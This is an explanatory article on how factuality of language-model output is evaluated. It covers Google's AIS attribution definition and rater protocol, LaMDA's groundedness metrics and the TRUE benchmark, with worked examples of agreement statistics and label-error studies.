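# How outside factuality evaluators reused Google's attribution and groundedness metrics

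## What is measured, what was reused, and what counts as agreement

Language models write fluent text that sometimes contains false or invented statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Factuality evaluation measures how often this happens. Checking every statement by hand is slow and expensive, so many evaluations use an automatic judge, a program that labels statements as supported or unsupported, and compare it with human raters on a sample. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google published several tools for this work: Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a definition of support with rules for human raters; a groundedness measure for the company's dialogue model LaMDA; TRUE, a benchmark for automatic judges; and a trained classifier that can replace the raters. Groups outside Google, including the ALCE, AttrScore and FActScore projects, built on some of these, and several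 software toolkits have their own scores with similar names. How much the outside groups reused, and whether their judges agree with human raters, depends on what exactly a judge has to decide.

### Truth, attribution and groundedness

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced AIS with a human study. In one example from the study, a small version of Google's text-generation model T5 answered a question about the awards won by Ann Veneman, a former US secretary of agriculture. It answered that Ann Veneman received the Award of Distinction from an agricultural college of the University of California, Davis, in 2009. The source passage contains the same award and year, but it refers to the recipient only as "she", and a later sentence lists further honours of a "veneman" with no first name.

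Three different questions arise about this answer:

- Is it true? Very probably. The passage reads like a piece of her biography, and every detail matches.
- Does this passage support it? Three of the five raters decided that it does not, because nothing in the passage establishes that "she" is Ann Veneman.
- Does any reliable source support it? The raters did not have to find out. A list of past winners on the university's website would settle the matter, whatever the passage contains.

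Attribution means support by the particular passage, regardless of whether the answer is true. One of the human-written reference answers in the same study describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is right, but the accompanying passage, which is about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical without the year, so the raters marked the answer as not attributable. If a passage gives the wrong year and a model copies it, the answer is false but fully attributable. The AIS instructions tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) follows the same rule in its benchmark, judging whether a text is consistent with its source regardless of the facts in the wider world.

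LaMDA's groundedness has no fixed passage. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, define it as a percentage: of all responses that make claims about the external world, how many make claims that authoritative external sources can support? That is closer to truth than attribution is, though the LaMDA team warns that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy. (Their printed rater instructions are closer still, since they ask whether the response is "factually correct" and have the rater look it up.)

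Users presumably want the truth, but these evaluations measure attribution, mainly because people can judge it. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, point out that most questions have several valid, subtly different answers, and that a reader who sees the source can decide how far to trust it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, also treat attribution as a way to avoid judging truth directly, and add that a claim supported by evidence can still be false. An attribution score of 90% therefore does not mean that 90% of the answers are true.

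### The systems and their judges

Many of the systems under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the language model's input before the model writes an answer. Some systems instead write the answer first and then look for a supporting passage. Either way, the presence of a passage does not prove that it supports the answer. A model given the right documents can still mix in information from its training, which is why Li and colleagues warn against equating retrieval with attribution.

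Some automatic judges use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An example in *TRUE* starts from a news item reporting that the American conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 92. A summary that gives her age as 87 contradicts the item. A summary that omits her age can still follow from it, while one that adds a cause of death neither follows from it nor contradicts it. For attribution, only entailment counts as support, so a contradiction and an unsupported addition both fail. An NLI classifier typically gives a pair of texts a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator picks a cut-off above which the answer counts as supported.

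An LLM judge replaces this specialised classifier with a prompted large language model. The prompt contains the evidence, the statement and an instruction to decide whether the evidence supports the statement. An evaluator can change the standard by rewriting the instruction, which makes the approach flexible but also makes scores harder to compare. Two toolkits can use the same model and the same name for a score but measure different things because their prompts differ.

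### What an outsider can take from a laboratory

Outside evaluators can reuse a metric's definition, rater instructions, labelled data or trained model, and how much of the original metric they keep depends heavily on which of these they reuse.

Of the things a group can reuse, a definition constrains its evaluation the least. A group that adopts "support by an identified source" as its standard can still measure it however it likes, and may well get different results than Google would have. Rater instructions settle cases that the definition leaves open, which a group using only the definition has to decide for itself. Under the AIS instructions, an answer that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" fails if the document gives only "1904", while an irrelevant answer passes if the document supports it.

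Labelled data record particular people's verdicts on particular outputs, so anyone can use them to test a judge without hiring raters. Anyone who does so also adopts the labelling conventions. *TRUE*, for example, gives each text a single yes-or-no label, so one wrong detail makes a whole summary inconsistent. Reusing a trained model means accepting its verdicts, including the wrong ones. If two outside benchmarks run the same classifier, they will tend to be wrong about the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

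Bohnet and colleagues, also at Google, combined the AIS definition and its two rater questions for human evaluation with an NLI classifier from the TRUE work for automatic evaluation. Thoppilan and colleagues cite AIS as a more precise approach than their own but print different instructions. A citation alone is therefore poor evidence of borrowing, and the wording of a question, the name of a dataset or the name of a model file in code is much better evidence.

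A shared term is weaker evidence of reuse than a citation, because a toolkit's developers could have taken a word like "faithfulness" from almost anywhere. Rashkin and colleagues list several earlier studies of "faithfulness" in summaries and table descriptions, and complain that researchers had no consistent terms for what they were evaluating. Honovich and colleagues use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

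Google's 2021 AIS paper came with the full rater guidelines. The journal version, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023), added the annotated data. Google opened a repository for the classifier, *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 7 December 2022. Its file page lists about 45 gigabytes of weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

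| Release | Kind of material | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Definition, rater instructions, labelled data | Full guidelines since 2021, annotated data since the journal version |
| LaMDA (Thoppilan and colleagues) | Definition, rater instructions | The printed groundedness questions, but not the model |
| TRUE benchmark (Honovich and colleagues) | Code for testing judges | The public code repository |
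| Attributed QA (Bohnet and colleagues) | Labelled data | All system answers, with human and automatic ratings |
| TRUE classifier (Google) | Trained model | Downloadable weights |

Outside evaluators can use LaMDA's groundedness questions to have raters assess any other chatbot, but without access to LaMDA they cannot reproduce the 73.2% groundedness that Thoppilan and colleagues reported for it.

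### Agreement on answers and agreement on systems

Suppose that a group has borrowed a judge and wants to know whether it works. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and the human raters give the same verdict on the same answer. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's average scores for whole systems match the human averages, or put the systems in the same order. A judge can do very well on systems and rather badly on answers, as a small invented example shows. One system produces 100 answers. The human raters mark 60 of them as supported, and so does the judge, but not the same 60:

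| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Humans: unsupported | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The humans and the judge both give the system a score of 60%. But the judge is wrong about 30 of the 100 answers, so its item-level accuracy is 70%. It accepts 15 answers that the humans rejected (false positives) and rejects 15 that they accepted (false negatives), and these errors cancel in the average.

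Even 70% flatters the judge, because some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a correction for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, here 0.70, and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if both sides kept their proportions of "supported" but handed out the labels at random. Both would then choose "supported" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "unsupported" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so $p_e$ = 0.52. Then

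$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. This judge's kappa is a little over one third.

The errors may not cancel for the next system. Suppose humans accept 55 of another system's 100 answers, and the judge makes 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. The judge's accuracy is again 70%, but it scores this system at 65%, above the system that the humans preferred. How well a judge ranks systems thus depends partly on which systems are compared.

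The gap between the two levels is real enough in Google's own results. For the best system without extra reranking in Attributed QA, the classifier's average was 66.3% and the human average 65.5%. Across systems the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. When Bohnet and colleagues compared the verdicts question by question, the correlation was "much lower and more variable", and they advise against reading much into individual scores. (A high correlation does not even require the averages to match. A judge that scored every system ten points too low would have a correlation of exactly 1.)

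Whether a judge needs to be accurate at the system level or on individual answers depends on the use. A developer checking whether a new version is better than the old one can tolerate errors that cancel out. Someone filtering out unsupported answers needs accuracy on each one, because any that the judge wrongly accepts will reach users. Honovich and colleagues use this argument to criticize the earlier practice of reporting only system-level correlations, and they score judges by ROC AUC instead.

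ROC AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen supported example a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If two supported answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. The judge in the table, which outputs only yes or no, has a ROC AUC of 0.69. The measure is useful because it needs no cut-off, but for the same reason it does not show how well a judge performs at a particular one. If all of a judge's scores were halved, its ROC AUC would not change, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it would reject every answer. ROC AUC therefore does not give the accuracy of a reused classifier that a benchmark runs at a fixed cut-off.

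Human raters disagree with one another, so their agreement has to be measured too. The reference verdict is usually a majority vote, so a judge that accepted the Veneman answer would count as wrong even though only three of the five raters rejected it. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it handles any number of raters and allows missing ratings. This suits the AIS study, where five people rated each output and could flag a broken output instead of rating it. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is 0.38, practically the same as kappa.

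Both statistics are sensitive to lopsided labels. If humans accept 90 answers out of 100 and a judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 90% and kappa is 0. The AIS ratings probably show a milder form of this. On attribution, pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time for both news summaries and conversational answers, but alpha was 0.69 for the summaries and 0.76 for the answers. Since the raw agreement was the same, the better explanation for this gap may be that the raters found the great majority of the summaries attributable, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Rashkin and colleagues suggest instead that the summaries were harder to rate because they were longer.

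## What Google's protocols asked human raters to do

Each rater in the AIS study answered two yes-or-no questions about an output: whether they could understand it, and whether the source supported all of it. The questions are based on a formal definition of attribution, which Rashkin and colleagues give first for sentences that make sense on their own and then extend to answers that depend on a conversation.

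### "According to P, s"

In Google's protocols, a standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. So does "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", because the time of speaking settles which years it covers. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, though the reason is less obvious. Anyone who lives to 26 was 25 at some point, so the sentence has no definite meaning until someone specifies when.

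A standalone proposition *s* is attributable to *P*, the passage or passages that the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the statement "According to P, s", reading *s* as of time *t*.

In the Harrison example, *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his debut solo album (November 1968). It doesn't state his age, but a hearer can work out that he was 25, since his birthday had passed by November, and can therefore affirm the sentence. The test thus allows inference, including arithmetic and reasoning that combines several passages.

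It does not specify how much inference is too much. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder example, in which the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and a system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first film. Two careful people could disagree about this example, and the "chosen level of confidence" is not defined as a number.

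Most answers in a conversation are not standalone propositions, so the definition uses their explicatures, which are paraphrases that keep a sentence's meaning in context but can be understood without that context. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, gets the answer, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". Its explicature is the long sentence above about Harrison and *Wonderwall Music*. The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature. The hearer then applies the "According to P" test to the explicature instead of the literal words.

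Write *E(c, s)* for the explicature of *s* in context *c*, where *c* consists of the preceding conversation and the time. An output is Attributable to Identified Sources if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. *s* is interpretable in *c*, so that *E(c, s)* exists.
3. *E(c, s)* is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)".

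The replies "it was 25" and "the band was The Beatles" would both fail the second condition, since it is unclear what "it" and "the band" refer to. The third condition rules out questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature but asserts nothing that a source could support. Rashkin and colleagues leave such outputs to future work, which is a gap for chatbots because they often end a turn with a question.

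### Two questions and a flag

The raters did not need to learn this terminology. In the first stage, the interface showed them the output and, for conversations, the earlier turns, but hid the source. They then answered whether all of the information was "interpretable to you".

Rashkin and colleagues found that raters judged interpretability strictly only when they could not see the source. People are used to cooperating with whoever is speaking to them, so they tend to repair unclear sentences, and a visible source makes this very easy. For example, one summary in the instructions begins "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9" but mentions neither an earthquake nor a place. A rater who had just read the article about Kathmandu might not notice that anything was missing, but a rater with only the summary would notice and should mark it as unclear.

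If the rater answered yes, they saw the source and were asked whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. They first had to work out what information the output provided, using the conversation but ignoring the source. They then applied an informal version of the formal test, putting "according to the document" in front of the output and deciding whether the result was accurate. To explain "accurate", the instructions quoted the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR. Raters had to imagine that they wrote the source and consider whether they would accept the output as a fair account of it.

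Raters answer the second question yes or no, so a partly supported output gets the same "no" as a completely invented one. In one training example, a user asks who has won the most valuable player award of basketball's All-Star Game most often, and the system lists six players with four awards each. The output fails because, according to the source, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant won it four times and the other four players three times. An output also fails for misleading wording or missing context. Rashkin and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions to keep a difficult task manageable, and they acknowledge that some uses need a finer measure.

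Raters were also supposed to flag an item instead of rating it if text was missing or garbled, if the source required expert knowledge (a table of the reactions in the Krebs cycle, for example), or if the source was too vague to check anything against. For example, a source sentence might place "the event" in the Bahamas without naming it, when the user had asked about a particular golf tournament.

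This last rule is hard to reconcile with the Ann Veneman answer, which most of the raters rejected instead of flagging, although its source was also vague. This affects the score because a rejection counts against the system, while a flagged rating is excluded.

Five people rated each output, and the majority decided. The published AIS score is the percentage of *interpretable* outputs that the majority found attributable, so it can mislead a reader who skips the interpretability column. Among the systems answering conversational questions, a small T5 model without task-specific training scored 82.6%, and the same model after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) scored 87.9%. But the raters could interpret only 43.0% of the first model's answers, compared with 99.0% of the second's. Multiplying the two percentages for each model gives the share of its answers that passed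 both stages, about 36% for the first and 87% for the second.

Later studies kept the two questions but calculated the score differently. Bohnet and colleagues count an answer as attributable only if it gets a "yes" to both questions, and report the result as a share of all test examples. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) uses three raters instead of five and requires at least two "yes" votes on attribution. It excludes an example if two or more raters flag it. If only one does, both of the others must vote "yes". An unintelligible answer lowers the attribution score in these two studies but lowers a separate score in the original study, so "AIS" percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

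### The raters and how far they agreed

Rashkin and colleagues used nine paid, full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, all native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. Their training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which they had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers checked the justifications for common errors and revised the instructions. The raters also collected cases they found hard for the researchers to decide, and recurring ones went into the guidelines.

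Annotators took more than six minutes on average to rate a conversational answer in the pilot and 73 seconds by the end of the study, partly because they no longer had to type justifications. Summaries still took over four minutes each. Although Rashkin and colleagues call these people crowd annotators, their work was very different from a task posted on a crowdsourcing site, where workers have an incentive to be quick. Training the annotators is part of the method, so an outside group that copies only the two questions does not fully reproduce it.

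The outputs came from four existing datasets. QReCC contains conversations in which a user asks a series of questions. Wizard of Wikipedia contains chats in which one speaker can draw on Wikipedia. CNN/DM pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with highlights that journalists wrote, and ToTTo pairs tables with one-sentence descriptions. The raters judged 200 outputs from each system, plus 200 human-written reference texts from each dataset.

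| Dataset | Source shown to raters | Alpha, interpretability | Alpha, attribution | Pairs agreeing on attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Retrieved passage | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | One sentence from Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| CNN/DM | Full news article | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
| ToTTo | Table with its titles | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

Raters agreed fairly well on attribution throughout. Their agreement on interpretability varied much more and was lowest for news summaries, which they had to understand without any context.

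Raters can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Rashkin and colleagues included systems whose order they could predict. As expected, a summarizer that copies sentences from the article scored higher than one that rewrites them, at 99.4% versus 87.2%. A small T5 model that answered QReCC questions without seeing the passage was expected to do badly, and it scored 25.2%.

Surprisingly, raters found only 54.1% of the interpretable human-written reference summaries in CNN/DM attributable, and only 15.6% of the human-written reference replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The writers had not been trying to stick to the source. One summary adds that Blackpool's football team is bottom of its league, which the article does not mention but sports readers presumably knew. Human-written text is therefore a poor substitute for human ratings, because a metric that rewards similarity to these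 references would often reward unsupported statements.

A project lead on the annotation team also audited samples of the ratings and approved 99% of those for conversational answers, 98% for summaries and 96% for tables. The audit covered only 4% of the conversational ratings, compared with 26% of the table ratings. Rashkin and colleagues consider the table figure the most representative because approval rates were lower in larger samples.

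### Where the experts were stricter

For a tougher check, two of the study's co-authors rated 50 examples from QReCC and 50 from CNN/DM. They used the same interface and worked separately, then discussed their answers until they agreed. They could also mark that either answer was acceptable.

| Dataset | Alpha among raters | Alpha, raters against experts | Raw agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
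| QReCC, attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 | 78% |
| CNN/DM, attribution | 0.69 | 0.61 | 86% |
| QReCC, interpretability | 0.91 | 0.54 | 81% |
| CNN/DM, interpretability | 0.46 | −0.04 | 60% |

The raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with the experts who wrote the definition. When the two groups differed, the raters tended to judge the output more leniently than the experts did.

Most of the attribution disputes in QReCC were about names. One user asks about a charity that the musician John Mayer works for. The system answers that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002. The passage gives the same fund and year but names the fund's creator only as "mayer". The raters accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it because the passage does not establish which Mayer it describes.

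The raters' judgment is understandable, because the passage lists several of Mayer's famous former girlfriends and anyone who has heard of him will supply the first name without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues say that such inferences from personal knowledge are unavoidable, even though their guidelines ask raters not to assume anything beyond the text. It was also easier for the experts to be strict, because they worked at their own pace, could discuss the cases, and knew the framework first-hand.

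Still, the experts' verdict is debatable. John Mayer's full name appears once in the passage, in a phrase about auctions of "exclusive john mayer items", and most readers would probably agree with the raters. Ann Veneman's full name never appears in her passage, and she is less famous, which may be why the majority was strict in her case.

These alphas compare individual ratings with the experts' consensus. A majority vote of five would remove some of the careless mistakes, but not the leniency that the raters share. An automatic judge that applied the written rules strictly would therefore lose points against the majority labels in cases where the experts would have agreed with it. With only 50 examples per dataset, it is uncertain how often this happens.

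Raters and experts agreed much less on the interpretability of news summaries, at slightly below the level expected by chance. One summary that the raters accepted and the experts rejected says that a television presenter left the letter "c" out of a word he wrote on a whiteboard, but does not give the word. Rashkin and colleagues are not troubled by this, because the interpretability question serves only as a filter and the raters mostly agreed with the experts on attribution. That is reasonable for comparing summarizers on attribution, but the interpretability scores for CNN/DM are a poor guide to how experts would rate the same texts.

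### LaMDA's raters had to find the evidence

LaMDA's groundedness starts from a chatbot's reply, which may come without any source. Thoppilan and colleagues define three measures. Let *N* be the number of all responses, *C* the number that make claims about the external world, and *S* the number whose claims authoritative or known sources can support. Then

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{S}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{informativeness} = \frac{S}{N}$$

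Groundedness and informativeness differ only in the denominator, which is the number of replies that make claims about the world for groundedness and the number of all replies for informativeness. A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it lowers informativeness but leaves groundedness unchanged. Informativeness is useful because a chatbot could otherwise get a high score by avoiding facts.

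For citation accuracy, let *K* be the number of responses with explicit claims about the world, leaving out well-known facts such as that horses have four legs, and let *U* be the number of these that cite the web addresses of their sources:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{U}{K}$$

The formula checks only whether a response cites a source, not whether the cited page supports the claim, so the metric's name overstates what it measures.

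The largest version of LaMDA reached 73.2% groundedness, 62.3% informativeness and 65% citation accuracy. Groundedness and informativeness share a numerator, so dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of responses that made claims about the world, about 85% (62.3 / 73.2). Of the 784 responses in the test, roughly 667 made such claims, of which about 488 had support and about 179 did not. Before fine-tuning, the same model had 57.9% groundedness and 41.3% informativeness, so only about 71% of its responses made such claims. Fine-tuning, which included teaching the model to use a search tool, was associated with more claims and a larger supported share of them.

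The rating had three steps. Raters first decided whether the conversation was understandable. They then decided whether the response contained any factual claims, and had to choose "yes" if they were unsure. A web address counted as a factual claim, but statements about the speaker, the user or people unknown to the public did not. Finally, raters used a search tool to check every claim in the response.

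At this last step they had to answer "no" if any of the information was not the "general consensus based on Search", or if a link did not open. A third option, "Not Sure", was for claims that they could not verify objectively and for controversial ones. Three people rated each response and the majority determined the label. (With three raters and three options, all of them can answer differently, and majority voting does not settle that case.)

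Rater agreement figures exist for AIS but not for groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters and made only a limited effort to check the ratings against expert ones. Without agreement figures, we can't tell whether an automatic judge that matched 80% of LaMDA's labels would be doing badly or about as well as another human rater.

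### One reply under both protocols

Both teams used dialogues from Wizard of Wikipedia, so we can compare how their rules treat the same kind of text. One human-written reply in the dataset begins "my parents are from kentucky!", then says that the writer has visited the state a few times and mentions that it is in the east south-central region. The AIS raters rejected the reply because its source, a Wikipedia sentence about Kentucky's location, does not support the claims about the writer's parents or travels.

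Under LaMDA's rules, the statements about the parents and the visits do not count as factual claims. Raters would check only the location, which is correct, so the reply would probably count as grounded. The 15.6% that human writers scored on this dataset under AIS therefore cannot be compared directly with LaMDA's 73.2%, even though the conversations come from the same collection.

A claim can also pass under AIS but not under LaMDA's protocol. If a response accurately repeats a source's mistake, it passes under AIS, but a LaMDA rater who searches for the claim will probably find the mistake and answer "no". If reputable sources contradict one another, the AIS rater needs to consider only the source on the screen, while the LaMDA rater should choose "Not Sure".

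An open search also makes ratings harder to repeat. In one published conversation, LaMDA gives the price of Ford shares as $14.24, which was correct at the time. A rater who looked it up a week later might well have found a different price. AIS fixes the source and the time of the statement, so a second group can check the rating against the same material years later.

On this evidence, Thoppilan and colleagues were right to call AIS the more precise approach. However, AIS can't be applied to replies without an identified source, which are common in ordinary chat, while LaMDA's protocol works for any reply. Developers of RAG toolkits often use "groundedness" as the name of a score for support by the retrieved passages, which is closer to AIS than to LaMDA's groundedness measure.

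### What an automatic judge would have to do

To give the same verdicts as AIS raters, and for the same reasons, a program would need to do the following:

- **Interpret the output before seeing the source.** A program that receives both texts together can work out from the source who "he" is, which is exactly the repair that the hidden source was there to prevent.
- **Reject unclear outputs.** A garbled answer made up of words from the passage should fail even though the words match.
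- **Check every detail.** Finding support for most of an answer is not enough, so a program that averages over its parts needs a rule for turning the average into a "no".
- **Draw ordinary inferences.** It should subtract Harrison's birth year from the album's release year. Whether it should also identify "mayer" as John Mayer depends on whether it is supposed to match the raters or the experts.
- **Ignore truth and relevance.** A large language model may have learned in training that the source is wrong, and would have to accept a faithful copy of the error anyway.
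- **Set aside items that nobody can rate.** A program that must always answer yes or no will turn a corrupted source into a failure by the system under test.

Imitating LaMDA's raters would take a different program, one that could separate factual claims from personal remarks, search for evidence, recognize when reliable sources agree, and answer "Not Sure". The entailment classifiers that later replaced AIS raters are reasonably suited to the second AIS question, but they don't handle the first question, the flag, or any of the search in LaMDA's protocol.

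## The TRUE benchmark and the outside metrics tested on it

Testing an automatic metric requires texts that people have already rated. Many existed by 2022, but each research group had collected its ratings with its own instructions and scale. For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues converted 11 existing English datasets to one format and ran a dozen metrics on them. Groups outside Google have since used the collection to test their own metrics.

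### Eleven rating schemes, one label

Each example in TRUE consists of a source, a second text, and a yes-or-no label for whether all the factual information in the second text is consistent with the source. The rule for deriving that label was different for almost every dataset.

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, generated by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5. Honovich and colleagues ignore the crowd workers' ratings and count a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary with two 5s and a 4 gets the same label as one with three 1s. Even under this rule, 81.6% of the summaries count as consistent.

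BEGIN contains replies from dialogue systems that were supposed to stick to a short passage from Wikipedia. Raters labeled each reply as one of five categories: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic or generic. TRUE converts entailment to "consistent" and the other four to "inconsistent". TRUE's definition of consistency covers only factual information and excludes chit-chat, so a generic reply without any facts should pass by default, but the conversion makes it fail.

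The labelling rules for the other datasets also vary. In FRANK and the two QAGS datasets, three raters judge each sentence by majority vote, and one inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. In the Q² dataset, a single researcher labelled each reply. The PAWS labels mark whether two sentences are paraphrases, which isn't quite the same as consistency, because a sentence that repeats half of its source is consistent with it but doesn't paraphrase it. Honovich and colleagues included PAWS anyway because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original, for example by swapping a record's producer and its drummer.

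Honovich and colleagues cite AIS to support their decisions to judge a text only against its source and to use yes-or-no labels. But none of TRUE's 11 datasets contains AIS ratings. TRUE also leaves out the conversation before a reply, which AIS raters use to interpret the reply.

### What the metrics scored

Honovich and colleagues report ROC AUC for each dataset, multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 is chance. The usual system-level correlations would not have worked for all of TRUE, because people wrote the claims in FEVER and VitaminC, and those datasets therefore have no competing systems to rank.

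Three metrics did clearly better than the rest:

- **The ANLI model** is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fine-tuned on a set of difficult NLI examples called Adversarial NLI. It reads the source and the text together, and its score is the probability of entailment. It is not the TRUE classifier that Google released later.
- **SummaC** compares every sentence of the text with every sentence of the source. It keeps the highest entailment score for each sentence of the text and averages these.
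- **Q²** generates questions from the text, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the two sets of answers.

The ensemble in the table averages the scores of these three metrics. Word overlap is a baseline that measures how many words the two texts share.

| Dataset | Consistent texts | ANLI model | SummaC | Q² | Ensemble | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (summaries) | 33.2% | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 76.1 |
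| SummEval (summaries) | 81.6% | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| MNBM (summaries) | 10.2% | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 76.6 | 46.2 |
| QAGS-CNNDM (summaries) | 48.1% | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 63.8 |
| QAGS-XSum (summaries) | 48.5% | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 51.1 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 33.7% | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Q² dataset (dialogue) | 57.7% | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 65.9 |
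| DialFact (dialogue) | 38.5% | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 72.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 44.2% | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 51.1 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 35.1% | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 49.9% | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 96.1 | 61.4 |
| Average without the last two | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

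The three metrics perform differently on individual datasets, even though their averages are within a point of one another. The ANLI model scores 13 points higher than Q² on QAGS-XSum and 8 points lower on DialFact. Averaging the metrics' scores helps so much because they make different mistakes. For the same reason, a metric's average across datasets is a poor guide to whether to use it for a particular kind of text.

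The strangest result is on BEGIN, where counting shared words works better than any of the three sophisticated metrics alone. Consistent replies in BEGIN share far more words with their sources than inconsistent ones (an average overlap of 0.55 versus 0.21). In PAWS the two figures are 0.94 and 0.93, and word overlap does barely better than chance.

A metric with a ROC AUC of about 80 can still make rather poor yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off chosen to balance false positives and false negatives, the ANLI model classified 72.9% of the SummEval summaries correctly, less than the 81.6% that a judge would have got right by accepting every summary.

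All three metrics did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens (here, roughly words). The ANLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens, which surprised Honovich and colleagues. It's hard to tell how much of the decline is due to length, because summaries may be harder to judge and nearly all the longer sources are paired with summaries. Apart from a few FEVER examples, every source of more than 200 tokens in this comparison comes from a summarization example, while the short ones come from dialogue, paraphrasing and fact-checking.

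### Wrong labels

Honovich and colleagues also read some of the examples themselves to see why the metrics had failed. Often the label was wrong:

| Examples checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 80 that all three best metrics misjudged | 35 (44%) |
| 100 that one or two of them misjudged | 27 (27%) |
| 100 chosen at random | 10 (10%) |

They conclude that the high error rates are specific to hard examples and not typical of the datasets in general. That is fair, but 10% is still a lot for a test on which good metrics score in the 80s. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a judge that always gives the correct yes or no gets a ROC AUC of 90. A judge with graded scores could do better if it is unsure about the same examples that the raters got wrong. Comparisons between good judges also depend mostly on hard examples, where the labels are worst.

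Nahum, Calderon and colleagues from the Technion and Google Research (2024) checked four of the datasets more systematically in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* Several large language models labeled 160 examples from each dataset. When the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers rated the example again without seeing either. The researchers found wrong labels in 21.2% of the BEGIN examples, 16.9% of MNBM, 8.1% of VitaminC and 6.2% of PAWS. These may be underestimates, since nobody checked examples on which the models agreed with the original label.

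Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the judges. GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 81 to 93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. A smaller classifier trained on these datasets' original labels fell from second place to eighth. The method somewhat favours language models, because a label could change only if it differed from the language models' combined verdict, which included GPT-4's. Still, the two researchers did not know the source of each verdict, so the direction of the change is probably right.

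One of their corrections would be debatable under AIS. The source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The researchers changed the label from "inconsistent" to "consistent" because "she" is Clinton. But they know that from the source, which AIS raters don't see at first, so the AIS verdict would depend on the missing conversation.

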